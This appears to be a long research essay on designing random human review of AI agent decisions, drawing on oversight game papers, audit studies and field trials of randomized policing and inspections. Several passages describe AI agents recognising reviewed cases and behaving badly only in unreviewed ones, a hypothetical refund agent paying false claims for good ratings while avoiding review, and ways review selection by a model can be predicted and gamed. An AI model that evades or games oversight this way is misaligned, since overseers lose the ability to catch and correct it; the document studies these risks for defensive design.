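If the auditor doesn't flag a solver's error, both models' mistakes go undetected. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose adding a judge, who could be a person. The judge reviews every answer that the auditor flags, plus a random share of the rest. The system makes the random selection only after the answer and the auditor's decision are final, and neither model has access to the selection beforehand. If the judge finds an error that the auditor missed, training can penalise both models.

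Suppose a second model screens the refund desk agent's 10,000 decisions and flags 300. Reviewers check all of those and use their other 200 reviews on a random sample of the remaining 9,700, a review rate of 2.1%. If the screening model flags half of the bad decisions, reviewers catch about 41% of them. If it flags none, they catch only 1.6%, but those few catches show that the screening has failed. Each bad decision found in the random sample has to be given more weight in the totals, as in Gibbs and colleagues' system, and here it counts as 48.5. The desk also shouldn't record unreviewed decisions as correct, or later training will treat missed errors as good examples.

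Random review guarantees that a bad answer has some chance of being exposed, but the penalty must still be large enough to outweigh the gain from giving one. Bad answers must also be more likely than good ones to be both sent to review and rejected by the judge. If the auditor flags mostly good answers and the judge wrongly rejects many of them, training could punish good behaviour more often than bad. Agarwal and colleagues report no experiment with this scheme.

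### Letting the model decide when to ask

In all these schemes, something outside the model decides which cases go to review. The model could instead make that decision itself, and since it may have more information about a case than any outside detector, its requests could be better targeted than random ones. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) is an early model of why a machine might accept human control. It considers a robot that can act or let a person decide whether to switch it off. If the person chooses rationally, the robot benefits from letting them decide, because they will stop only harmful actions. But the robot gains less by deferring the more strongly it expects its action to be good.

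*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends this to a series of decisions. At each step, the model either acts alone ("play") or defers ("ask"), while the person chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The person can change an action only if the model asks and the person oversees.

Overman and Bayati prove that a model that benefits by asking less can't harm the person by doing so, under two conditions. The first is that both sides' interests contain a shared component, and a change in either side's behaviour affects that side's own interests only through this component. So if the model gains by asking less, the shared component must have risen. The second is that the rest of the person's interests, which depends on the model's behaviour, doesn't fall when the model asks less.

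The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the model and the person the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. Overman and Bayati prove that if any safe arrangement exists, one with the least oversight is stable, meaning neither side can reduce the small penalties by changing its behavior alone without compromising safety. But assuming identical rewards removes most of the conflict. If each side's reward can differ slightly from a shared one at every step, the guarantee weakens quickly. With future rewards discounted by 1% per step, the person could lose up to 400 times the per-step difference.

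One experiment tested the idea on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the model consulted the person, played by a second language model, at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. Both models trained on scenarios whose risks the designers had already specified. The experiment shows that two cooperative models can learn when to consult each other, but it does not test human reviewers or a model that tries to avoid them.

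Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds private information. The person knows what they value, while the model knows how good its proposed action is. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot discovers that a shelf is about to collapse. Its supervisor thinks there is a 30% chance that the robot's plan is dangerous. A dangerous plan is worth −840 to her on average and a safe one +430, so to her the plan looks worth

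0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

The supervisor would let the robot go ahead even if it asked, because she doesn't treat the question as a warning. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses. If both understood that the robot asks only when it sees danger, she would stop it when it asked. Requests are more useful as warnings when they are rare. People who approve nearly all of an agent's requests, as users of Claude Code do, may be in a similar position to the supervisor.

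The best policy in Tong's single-decision game involves no randomness. Each type of robot should either always ask or never ask, because the two sides share a reward and have no reason to be unpredictable to each other. The clearest results also assume that the person can only accept or reject the plan, and that her preferences give no information about whether it is dangerous. Tong does not solve for the best policy when decisions are repeated.

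These guarantees fail for the refund agent that has learned to pay false claims to get good ratings, because it has an incentive not to request human review of the claims that people should see. The desk could still use the agent's requests to find difficult cases, but it would also need a rule outside the agent's control that selects some of its other decisions for review.

### When a model can recognise a review

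An outside rule can also fail if the model can tell which cases people will review, because the model can then behave well in those cases and badly in the others. Suppose the agent recognises every reviewed case and makes bad payments in 10% of the rest. At a 5% review rate, 9.5% of all its decisions are bad, but reviewers find none of them. Reviewing half of the decisions would reduce that share to 5%, and reviewers would still find no bad payments.

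Imperfect recognition also weakens deterrence. If the agent recognises 80% of reviewed cases and never mistakes an unreviewed case for a reviewed one, only about 1% of the cases it thinks are unreviewed will be reviewed. To bring that back to 5%, the desk would have to review about 21% of all decisions.

*Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) proves that random audits cannot reliably estimate misconduct when an agent can detect them in advance, and that auditing more often does not fix this. In one measurement, a model that had received malicious instructions attempted violations 7.5 percentage points more often when it saw no audit notice than when it saw one. The paper does not establish that models do this without such instructions.

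Agarwal and colleagues propose choosing real cases for review only after the agent has made its decision. This gives the agent nothing to recognise beforehand. Planted cases are harder to protect because the agent sees them before it acts and may notice that something is artificial. A clean record on planted cases could therefore mean only that the agent is good at spotting them.

If the agent can't tell planted cases from real ones, they can improve its behaviour as well as measure it. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* models a developer who cannot punish an AI system but can hide whether a task is real or a test. A system with bad aims may then reveal itself during a test, or behave well in real use in case it is still being tested. If nine in ten of the refund agent's cases were convincing tests, nine in ten of its bad payments would cost the desk nothing, and a computer could check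 the test results against known answers without taking reviewers' time. But the desk would have to run 90,000 tests a day alongside its 10,000 real claims, and an agent that kept notes between cases might learn to tell them apart.

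## What has happened where inspections were made unpredictable?

The case for random review has so far rested mostly on models, simulations and laboratory games. Police forces, coast guards and regulators have also tried unpredictable inspections, and some have measured the results. The best-known examples come from counter-terrorism, where results are hardest to measure. The results are clearer in studies of drunk drivers, fish sellers and polluters, though they don't all support randomness.

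### Airports, flights and harbours

In August 2007, the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to choose which roads get vehicle checkpoints and which terminals get bomb-sniffing dogs. They have too few officers to cover every entrance road and terminal, and a patient attacker could look for gaps. James Butts, then head of law enforcement at the city's airports, estimated in Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* that terrorists may watch a target for 18 to 36 months.

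*Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes how the program produces a schedule. Security experts estimate how much an attack on each target would benefit the attacker and harm the airport, with and without police there. They can enter several types of attacker, such as a well-funded group and an amateur, and the probability of each. The program solves a security game to find the best patrol probabilities, then randomly draws a schedule from them. Officers can force or forbid a checkpoint at a given place and time, but they have chosen not to change the schedules.

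The police wanted help because their old schedules were predictable. Officers had rotated checkpoints and varied the cycle by hand, but they never put a checkpoint in the same place two days in a row. Anyone who saw one on a road could be sure it would be somewhere else the next day.

A second program, IRIS, assigns undercover air marshals to international flights. The US Federal Air Marshal Service began a trial of it in October 2009. Each marshal has to fly a workable series of flights that ends at home, and there are too many flights for experts to rate one by one. In a test with 2,571 flights, rating each flight would have required experts to enter 10,284 values. They instead rated features that many flights share, which required only 114 values.

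The US Coast Guard has used a third program, PROTECT, in the port of Boston since April 2011. An, Shieh and colleagues (2012) report in *PROTECT* that the program randomises when a patrol starts, which parts of the harbour the boat visits and what the crew does in each. It also allows for attackers who usually pick the targets that look best to them but sometimes mistakenly pick worse ones. The Coast Guard later extended the program to New York and then, as The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles* reports, to Los Angeles and Long Beach.

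Random schedules did not always look random to the staff. One user in Boston thought PROTECT might be broken because none of its patrols over 60 days had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. But 60 patrols that each start at a random hour will miss about two of the 24 hours on average.

There are three kinds of evidence that these programs work, and most of it is indirect. The first kind comes from computer models. In simulations that used the airport's own estimates, three dogs on ARMOR's schedules protected the terminals better than six dogs sent out uniformly at random. Uniform schedules scored 19% lower than IRIS's in the largest test, which used real flights but invented payoffs. These scores were calculated with the same game model that the programs solve. They show that weighting patrols by the value of each target helps if the experts' estimates are right and attackers behave as assumed, but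 neither condition was tested.

Coast Guard staff who play attackers also assessed Boston before and after PROTECT was introduced and thought deterrence had improved, though An and colleagues give no figures. The Air Marshal Service evaluated IRIS internally and disclosed only that it met the requirements. Jain and colleagues suggest that the strongest evidence for the programs may be that security forces keep using them. Continued use is a sign that staff find the schedules convenient and credible, but it is weak evidence of how they affect attackers.

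According to Coast Guard records, patrols in Boston used to peak on one day of the week and thin out on another. After PROTECT was introduced, that pattern disappeared and crews visited the more valuable targets consistently more often, so the patrols became harder to exploit. Crews also began reporting illegal activity in the port, where there had been no documented reports before, but they had received new guidance on how to patrol at about the same time.

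At the Los Angeles checkpoints, police found 30 drug offences in 2008, compared with four in the 15 months before ARMOR, nearly a tenfold increase in the monthly rate. However, the number of checkpoints also varied, and Jain and colleagues warn against reading much into the comparison. ARMOR also took away much of the officers' discretion over which cars to search, so airport employees, who weren't used to being searched, were searched more often. That could have raised the number of offences found even if the choice of roads had made no difference.

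None of this evidence measures the effect on terrorism, because attacks are too rare. Suppose an airport faces an average of one attack every ten years. Two years would pass without an attack 82% of the time if security stayed the same, and 90% if new patrols halved the risk. Two quiet years are therefore almost no evidence that the patrols work. A controlled experiment would be little better. Jain and colleagues considered alternating old and new schedules for six months or a year, but everything else that affects security would have had to stay constant, and attackers watching the airport would have seen a mixture of the two schedules.

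An organisation that reviews an AI system for rare and catastrophic actions is in the same position. It can measure its review rate, its catch rate on planted cases and whether its schedule has a pattern, but it will probably never see enough real incidents to measure deterrence directly.

### Fare checks on trains

Passengers on the Los Angeles Metro had to buy a ticket but could board without one, and officers moved around the system checking tickets. Yin, Jiang and colleagues, in *TRUSTS*, designed a program to make these patrols unpredictable. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports that when officers tried to use it, late trains and medical emergencies interrupted them so often that they couldn't keep to their schedules. The researchers rebuilt the program so that officers who fell behind could get a new random schedule on a phone, starting from wherever they were.

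Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues tested the new version on 21 weekdays in July and August 2013 and reported the results in *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*. A team of two officers patrolled the 22 stations of the Blue Line for up to two hours a day. They followed schedules weighted towards the busiest trains and stations on 11 days and uniformly random schedules on the other ten. They weren't told which kind of schedule they were following. A capture means a warning, a citation or an arrest.

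| Average per 30 minutes | Weighted random | Uniform random |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.8 | 60.9 |
| Captures | 15.5 | 9.6 |
| Captures per 100 passengers checked | 16.0 | 15.7 |

The weighted schedules led to 63% more captures, nearly all because officers spent more of their time where there were passengers and so checked more people. The officers were no better at finding passengers without tickets among those they checked.

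*Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes the train program as the only security game that researchers had truly evaluated in the field. But both schedules in the trial were random, so the trial can't show that random patrols beat predictable ones. Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge that officers posted permanently at the busiest stations might have caught just as many people, at least until passengers noticed. Three weeks of short patrols gave passengers little chance to notice anything. The researchers wanted to run a longer experiment, perhaps a year, to see how passengers would adapt, but transit police are reluctant to disrupt their work for that long.

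The officers could abandon a schedule if they thought another place would be more productive. They did so on eight of the ten uniform days and on none of the weighted ones. Staff who think a random assignment is pointless will tend to work around it. A reviewer at the refund desk may do the same with an obviously innocent claim by approving it at a glance.

The number of captures is also an awkward measure of success, because it falls when deterrence works. Fare inspection involves a similar conflict over clothing. According to the study *Visible or Covert?* (2026), uniformed inspectors make passengers more aware of the risk of being caught, which should deter evasion, while inspectors in plain clothes are more likely to catch people. A transit company that judged its inspectors only by captures would tend to put them in plain clothes, even if uniforms led more people to pay.

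*Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) describes a counter-terrorism exercise from the same Los Angeles project. Eighty officers patrolled ten stations, first on schedules people had drawn up and then on ones generated by the program. Observers filled in a questionnaire about security every half hour and rated the program's schedules higher on 11 of 12 points. But the program's schedules always came second, after the officers had practised for three hours, and the observers rated only how secure the stations seemed.

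### Rotating checkpoints in Rajasthan

A much larger experiment gave people time to adapt and measured harm instead of captures. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports on a campaign against drunk driving, run with the police in Rajasthan, India. It covered 223 police stations in 2010 and 2011. Enforcement had been almost non-existent, and on 925 nights, surveyors at stations outside the campaign saw only seven checkpoints.

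Each local police chief ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. The researchers then randomly divided the police stations into three groups. One group held every checkpoint at the best place and, as far as possible, on the best day of the week. Another rotated among all three places on random days, and a control group held no extra checkpoints. The checkpoints ran from 7 to 10 p.m., one to three times a week, for one to three months.

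The table shows the change compared with the control group, during the campaign and the three months after it.

| | Night accidents | Night deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All stations with checkpoints | −17% | −25% |
| Rotating checkpoints | −35% | −36% |
| Fixed checkpoints | no significant change | no significant change |

The paper's abstract gives the 17% and 25% as the effect of rotating checkpoints, but the detailed results give them as the average for all stations with checkpoints. Either way, rotating checkpoints account for most of the benefit. The figure for deaths is imprecise, and the difference between rotating and fixed checkpoints is statistically significant only for accidents.

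Other data suggest that drivers were avoiding the fixed checkpoints. The more often police checked the same place, the fewer drunk drivers they caught there each night. The number did not fall at rotating checkpoints. Police caught about 10% more drunk drivers per night at those than at the fixed ones, even though two of the three rotating locations were expected to be worse for catching them. That difference could be due to chance, but if drivers had not been avoiding the fixed checkpoints, police should have caught fewer at the rotating ones.

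After the campaign, the researchers asked every station to hold one last checkpoint at its second-best place, and 109 did. Stations with rotating checkpoints caught 63% fewer drunk drivers there than the control group. Stations with fixed checkpoints caught 32% fewer, although they had never checked that road before, so drivers had not simply moved to the next road. Some drivers who met a checkpoint on the main road probably assumed the police were on the others too. In the fixed group this effect wore off after about 39 days.

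The rotating stations in the experiment were less predictable than the fixed ones, but they also covered three roads instead of one. A station that visited the three roads in a published order would have covered as many roads. The results therefore favour spreading checks out and varying them, but they don't show how much of the effect came from unpredictability alone.

Banerjee and colleagues also used the results to model how drivers learn. Drivers started with almost no idea how likely they were to meet a checkpoint on the main road, so a few trips quickly changed their estimates. In simulations, the best campaign for these drivers lasted 100 days, long enough to convince them that the police were checking every road. For drivers who knew the campaign's intensity and length from the start, the best campaign lasted only 20 days and put 90% of checkpoints on the main road. This fits the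 earlier argument that concentrating enforcement sometimes works better than spreading it. The better choice depends on what people already believe, which the police may not know until they have run a campaign.

### Inspections that people can see coming

Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, for part of the year, but market vendors often sell it anyway. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a randomised trial in which inspectors visited some vendors on a predictable schedule and others on an unpredictable one. The trial also varied how often inspectors came. To find out what vendors did when no inspector was there, the researchers sent mystery shoppers, who posed as ordinary customers and tried to buy hake.

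Predictable visits reduced illegal sales less than unpredictable ones. More surprisingly, frequent visits reduced them less than infrequent ones. The researchers had hoped that frequent inspections would stop vendors from shifting their sales to other days or nearby markets. But according to a research brief on *Slippery Fish*, vendors who were visited often seem to have learned the inspectors' routine sooner, and they became better at hiding the fish or freezing it.

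This is consistent with the deterrence condition, under which a higher review rate makes cheating less attractive if the catch rate stays the same. In Chile, each visit seems to have made the next one less effective. Suppose the refund desk doubled its review rate from 12.5% to 25%, and the extra reviews taught fraudsters which details reviewers look for. If the catch rate fell from 80% to below 40%, the detection probability would be lower than before. This is a reason to tell rejected claimants as little as possible about how a reviewer recognised the fraud, although honest customers need enough of an explanation to appeal.

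This finding depended on the mystery shoppers, because inspectors who saw no hake on the stalls could have concluded that vendors were obeying the ban.

The researchers also tried an information campaign that discouraged customers from buying hake during the ban. A 2019 version of *Slippery Fish* reports that the campaign achieved two-thirds of the effect of the best inspection scheme and was almost as cost-effective. The government chose to expand the campaign, which was easier to run. An AI company might similarly find that removing the reward for abuse is simpler than designing a better review schedule. For example, a retailer that required customers to return goods before getting a refund would have fewer false claims to detect.

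American air-quality monitoring is a natural experiment in fully predictable inspection. Many official monitors measure particle pollution only once every six days, and the government publishes the dates in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), the economist Eric Zou compared satellite readings of the same areas on monitored and unmonitored days. The air was about 1.6% dirtier when the monitors were off. The gap was larger at times of high pollution, when an area was more likely to break the federal standard. Local governments also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, so officials may have been helping to produce the clean readings.

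The average gap of 1.6% is small, probably because most sources of pollution, such as traffic and heating, can't easily stop for a day. A false refund claim is far easier to postpone. If the desk reviewed every claim on one published day in six, its average review rate would be 16.7%, above the 12.5% needed to deter a false $100 claim, but fraudsters would file on the other five days. The desk would also find very little fraud on its review days, so any estimate of the fraud rate based on those days would be too low.

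Matthew Makofske's research on food-safety inspections found that kitchens that can anticipate an inspection do better in it than those taken by surprise. When several kitchens share a building, the inspector's arrival at the first one alerts the rest, even if no timetable was published.

### When targeted or certain inspections work better

Two other large field experiments show the limits of random inspection. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes the first, which they ran with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The regulator roughly doubled the number of inspections at a randomly chosen half of 960 industrial plants, and had to assign the extra visits at random instead of letting officials choose.

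The plants that received the extra inspections complied only slightly better than the others. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials had chosen. When officials chose which plants to visit, they concentrated heavily on those they suspected. Half of all plants got less than one visit a year, while the dirtiest could expect up to ten. Duflo and colleagues estimated, using a model fitted to the experiment, that the officials' inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. They also found that officials had rather poor information about which plants were dirty, so better monitoring would have helped further.

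The experiment is strong evidence against replacing informed judgement with uniform sampling. But a factory can't easily change the things that make officials suspicious, such as its industry, size or record, whereas a claimant can rewrite a claim in seconds. Officials' discretion is therefore likely to be more valuable against factories than a fixed score would be against people who can test it. The experiment also compared random visits with officials' own choices, which are hard for outsiders to predict and may be unpredictable enough without a lottery.

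Inspectors with discretion also have to be honest. In an earlier experiment in Gujarat, published in 2013, the same four economists studied private auditors whom the plants chose and paid. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher, much as fraudsters keep their scores just below a threshold. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. Randomness helped to check the inspectors here, and a refund desk could use it the same way by sending a random few of its reviewers' decisions to a second reviewer.

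In the second experiment, Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) tested the effect of making audits certain, using more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. Olken had some villages told before construction began that auditors would definitely check theirs. To measure theft, engineers dug into the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour should have cost, and compared that with what the village had reported spending.

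In villages with the normal audit rate, about 28% of the reported spending was missing. Making an audit certain reduced that share by about eight percentage points. This large reduction did not depend on surprise, since everyone knew the auditors were coming. But most of the theft continued even when an audit was certain, perhaps because auditors overlooked much of it or the penalties were too weak. More of the officials' relatives also got jobs on the projects, so officials seem to have moved to a form of corruption that auditors were less likely to question.

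The experiment tested no audit rates between 4% and 100%, so it can't show whether auditing one village in four at random would have worked nearly as well. It does suggest that checking every case is worth the expense when there are few cases and each involves a lot of money. An AI system that handles ten large payments a day could send all of them to a person instead of choosing some at random.

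Surprise mattered in the fish markets but not on the roads, probably because the evidence lasts longer on a road. A vendor can hide fish when an inspector is due and bring it out again afterwards, but a village that has built a thin road can't thicken it the night before an audit. The records of an AI system are more like roads in this respect. If the refund desk keeps a tamper-proof record of every claim and payment, a fraudster gains nothing from knowing that reviewers work on Mondays, as long as the reviewers can pick claims from the whole week and recover the money, and the fraudster doesn't know which claims they will pick.

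### What carries over to AI systems

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published trial comparing random human review with a fixed threshold in a working AI product, though companies may have run such trials privately. The closest published studies address only parts of the problem. Anthropic's study of permission prompts measured how often people recognise a dangerous command, and Agarwal and colleagues trained two models to respond to each other's incentives. Neither study measured how users of a real system behave when review becomes less predictable.

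Some of the field evidence should still apply to AI systems. People adapted to predictable inspections in Chile, in American cities and probably in Rajasthan, though few of them can have studied the schedule closely. There is no obvious reason to expect users of an AI system to adapt less, particularly when they can tell from a slow response which cases went to review. The Gujarat results are also likely to carry over wherever the risk score contains real information that users can't easily change.

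The most convincing studies also measured misbehaviour separately from the inspections. They used accident records, mystery shoppers, satellites and engineers with digging tools.

A script, however, could learn a review rate much faster than a driver could learn how often police set up checkpoints. A driver in Rajasthan learned by going out for an evening and seeing whether he met a checkpoint. A good estimate of a 5% review rate requires about 460 observations, which would take 15 months at one a night. A script that submitted ten claims a minute would need 46 minutes, if nothing stopped it.

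When people learn faster, the benefits of enforcement also fade sooner after it stops. In Rajasthan, accidents stayed lower for three months after the last checkpoint, partly because drivers couldn't tell that the campaign had ended. Suppose the refund desk reviewed 12.5% of claims and then stopped. If reviews were visible, a prober who submitted 40 honest claims and saw none reviewed would have good reason to think something had changed, because this would happen only 0.5% of the time at the old rate. An AI company therefore shouldn't expect a burst of enforcement to keep working afterwards unless the company limits how fast each user can submit cases or hides which cases people review.

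The people and businesses inspected in these studies also had something to lose that was difficult to replace. The police in Rajasthan impounded drunk drivers' vehicles, a fish vendor has a stall and regular customers, and a factory can't reopen the next day under another name. Someone with many throwaway accounts can easily replace one that is closed, so the effects would probably be smaller on services that let anyone open an account in a minute.

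Inspectors have to travel, and a police station in Rajasthan could manage no more than three checkpoints a week. They may also skip a checkpoint or drift to a busier station. A computer can score every refund claim, draw a new random number for each and follow the result exactly. But human review doesn't grow as easily as the number of cases. Police at the Rajasthan checkpoints stopped 13% of passing vehicles, while the refund desk can review only 5% of claims and some AI companies review far less than that. A company that reviews one case in 2,000 can't assume it will see the same deterrence as the checkpoints.

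These field studies are even weaker evidence about AI models that misbehave on their own, which may not respond to penalties as the drivers, vendors and village officials did.

High volume makes a proper trial practical. The refund desk could assign half of its accounts to a fixed threshold and half to a partly random rule, with the same number of reviews for each. In place of mystery shoppers, it would need to check a separate random sample of claims from both groups after payment, without telling the claimants. Suppose 1% of claims are false under the fixed threshold and 0.5% under the random rule, and reviewers recognise 80% of them. The desk would need to check about 5,800 claims from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take nearly four months at 100 checks a day across both groups. The main difficulty is that fraudsters with accounts in both groups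 could move their false claims to whichever group was easier to cheat, which would exaggerate the difference between the two rules.

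## How should the random choice be made, and what should be disclosed?

Tests of current models suggest that telling the refund desk's AI agent to pick some claims at random for human review would go wrong, even if the agent were honest and picked about the right number. This would be the easiest way to add random review, because the agent already reads every claim.

### When a language model does the picking

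In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave four models an instruction of this kind. The models handled invented customer requests one at a time, under a company policy of sending about 1% of them to human review at random. Each request included a long random identifier, like an order number.

In the first batch of 1,008 requests, GPT-6 Sol chose nine for review, GPT-6 Luna four, Claude Sonnet 5 two and Gemini 3.8 Flash none. About 95% of the summaries of Gemini's reasoning described approval as the default or the most likely answer, which suggests why it chose none. Approval is the most likely answer for any single request, but a model that always gives the most likely answer never sends anything to review.

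GPT-6 Sol came close to the target, but largely by reading identifiers as numbers and choosing the low ones. In a second batch of 1,008 requests, 18 identifiers fell in the lowest 1% of the possible range. The model chose 17 of those 18 and none of the other 990. A manager who saw only the 1.7% review rate would have had little reason to worry.

A fraudster who knew this rule could place several orders and file false claims only on those with high numbers. Ezaki and colleagues calculate that 300 requests with identifiers the model tends to pass over would have at most about a 67% chance of triggering any review, compared with 95% under a true 1% lottery. The real chance may be much lower, since GPT-6 Sol chose none of the 989 such requests in the first batch.

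Some databases create identifiers that begin with the date and time, which can also distort the review rate. All such identifiers created in September 2026 lie about 0.6% of the way up the range. GPT-6 Sol sent 37 of 48 requests with these identifiers, written without hyphens, to review when the policy set a 1% rate, and none when the rate was 0.5%.

Stricter instructions did not solve the problem, because all four models stopped choosing anything when the researchers told them not to base the choice on any part of the request. Using several copies of a model doesn't guarantee independent choices either. In a separate task, each agent in a group of four GPT-6 Sol agents had to take part in something independently with probability 1/3. When all four saw the same identifier, they made the same choice in 61% of groups, compared with the 18% expected from independent choices.

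The models did far better when each request came with a random number from outside the model. Each of the four followed the number in at least 1,004 of 1,008 answers. Only six of those numbers called for a review. Each model chose review all six times, but a model that missed one review in ten would still get all six right about half the time. The requests were synthetic, and nobody tried to exploit the models' habits, so the study doesn't show how quickly real senders would discover those habits.

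### Drawing the number in code

Ezaki and colleagues recommend generating the random numbers in trusted code, meaning ordinary software that neither the senders nor the AI agent can change. They did not test a system in which the code also makes the choice, but comparing two numbers takes one line, so there is little reason to involve a model. For each refund claim, the code would:

1. record the claim and the agent's decision, so that neither can change afterwards;
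2. work out the review probability from the claim's size and risk score;
3. draw a number between 0 and 1;
4. send the claim to a reviewer if the number is below the review probability;
5. log the probability, the number, the result and the version of the rule.

With a review probability of 12.5%, a draw of 0.093 sends the claim to a reviewer and a draw of 0.441 does not. Recording the agent's decision first prevents a dishonest agent from behaving well only when it sees a review coming. The log must include the probability because the desk needs it later to weight the false claims that reviewers find.

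The random choice must come from a generator built for security. The default generator in many programming languages is meant for simulations, and someone who sees enough of its output can predict the rest. A guessable starting value is just as dangerous. A generator started from the time of day in seconds can produce only 86,400 possible sequences, few enough for a laptop to test each one against the reviews a claimant has seen.

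Independent draws also make the number of reviews vary from day to day. At a review rate of 5%, the desk would exceed its limit of 500 reviews on nearly half of all days. At 4.5%, it would do so on fewer than one day in 100. When the day's reviews run out, the code should keep drawing and let a few claims wait until the next morning, because otherwise every later claim that day would escape review.

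### Draws that repeat

The desk may want each purchase to keep the same draw, so that a claimant can't get a new one by resubmitting. It could store the first draw or recompute it each time with a keyed hash. A hash function turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text, and a keyed hash also mixes in a secret key. To get the draw, the code hashes the order number with the key and scales the result to between 0 and 1. Order 48213 might always give 0.0317, for example, on any of the desk's computers that held the key.

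If the review probability depends on the risk score, a claimant could still resubmit with milder wording until the probability fell below the fixed number. The desk should therefore use the highest probability assigned to any version of the claim.

If the hash used no secret key, anyone who knew the function could work out the draws for their own orders. A claimant with ten orders and a review rate of 12.5% would find that about nine of them would not be drawn for review, and could file false claims only on those. A leaked key would have the same effect, and the desk could not detect the leak from its review rate.

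To detect a leaked key, the desk could also choose a small sample with fresh random draws. While the key is secret, the share of false claims should be about the same in this sample as in the one chosen by the hash. If the fresh sample has a clearly higher share, somebody may be predicting the hash. Changing the key every month limits the damage from a leak, but each purchase should keep the key from the month when the customer made it, because otherwise every new key would give old purchases another draw.

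The desk also needs a separate random draw for each purpose. Suppose it reviews the 5% of claims with draws below 0.05, then sends those with draws below 0.1 to a second reviewer, intending to double-check a tenth of the first reviewers' decisions. Every reviewed claim has a draw below 0.05, so the second reviewer would get all of them. Ezaki and colleagues note that online experiments avoid this problem by including a different input in the hash for each experiment.

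### Checking the draw afterwards

A secret draw helps stop claimants from gaming the selection, but the desk could still manipulate it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) points out that someone picked at random may wonder whether an official singled them out on a whim. Publishing the program wouldn't settle this, because a random program can produce any result. An official could also run it repeatedly until it gave the result they wanted, or reorder the cases so that a favoured person got a favourable number.

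Insiders have rigged supposedly random draws. *Accountable Algorithms* describes an employee of an American lottery association who installed software on the computer that drew the numbers and used it to buy winning tickets. Similarly, an employee at the refund desk could rig the selection so that a friend's claims never went to review.

Edward Felten, one of the paper's co-authors, had already described a solution in *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2012 blog post for Princeton's CITP. In his example, airport security gives 5% of travellers a fuller search, and the selection should be impossible to predict but open to anyone to check later. The method uses a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The agency publishes a sealed value in the morning, which others can't read until the agency opens it and the agency can't change in the meantime.

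The agency chooses a secret number, R, and publishes a commitment to it. Officials then roll dice in public to get a second number, Q. The sum R + Q is the key for the day. When a traveller arrives, a selection function that works like a keyed hash combines the key with the traveller's name and returns "yes" or "no". At the end of the day, the agency reveals R, so any traveller can recompute their own result.

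Travellers can't predict the result because they don't know R, and the agency can't rig it because the dice are rolled after it commits to R. If officials rolled the dice first, they could try different values of R until the function selected the traveller they wanted to search, which would take about 20 attempts on average.

This method exposes cheating afterwards but doesn't prevent it. In reply to readers, Felten also agreed that the "name" has to be unique and outside the traveller's control. Otherwise, a smuggler could send an accomplice through first and, if nobody searched the accomplice, follow under the same name. He suggested adding the time to the calculation or always searching people who return on the same day.

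The refund desk could use the same method with order numbers. It could replace the dice with a public source of random numbers, such as the one run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Some people distrust that source because of the National Security Agency's influence on the institute's past standards, so *Accountable Algorithms* suggests mixing several sources.

The desk would have to wait longer than a day to reveal its secret key. If customers have 30 days to return goods, they can still file claims on March purchases at the end of April, so the March key must stay secret until May. Once the desk reveals it, a customer whose order the key had selected, but who got a refund in two seconds, would know that the desk had skipped the review, so a manager who quietly cancelled reviews to save money would risk discovery.

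Checking is harder when the review probability depends on a secret risk score, because customers would need to know their own probability, which would reveal something about their score. *Accountable Algorithms* proposes a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The desk would publish commitments to its rule, the details of the claim and the result, then prove that applying the rule to those details gives that result. Such proofs can be slow to compute, and most retailers would probably find it easier to let an outside auditor inspect the log.

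The auditor should compare the log with the desk's payments, because an employee could keep a claim out of the draw. The log should go to a separate computer with restricted access, since anyone who can rewrite it can hide what they did.

### Publishing the review rate

Probers who have seen only a few results can overestimate or underestimate the review rate. Publishing the rate would correct their mistakes, which would help the desk if the rate is high enough to deter fraud and hurt it otherwise.

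The laboratory evidence is mixed. Some early experiments favoured vagueness. *Institutional Uncertainty and Taxpayer Compliance* (Alm, Jackson and McKee, 1992) found that uncertainty about the audit rate increased compliance when participants' taxes didn't affect public spending. *A Survey of Experiments on Tax Compliance* (Fonseca and Myles) describes a 1982 experiment by Friedland in which 13 law students received either precise or vague information about the odds of an audit. When fines were low, students declared 83% of their income if the information was vague and 79% if it was precise. When fines were high, they declared about 86% either way. With so few students, the difference could easily be due to chance.

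Vagueness also makes it harder to benefit from a higher rate. In another 1982 experiment that Fonseca and Myles describe, Spicer and Thomas told 18 students the exact audit rate, which was 5%, 15% or 25% depending on the round. They told another 18 only that it was "low", "medium" or "high", and told a third group nothing. The share of tax evaded fell significantly with the audit rate only among those who knew the numbers. The group given verbal descriptions evaded less often when the rate was higher, while the group given no information did not respond. If the refund desk more than doubled its review rate without telling anyone, fraud might take a long time to fall.

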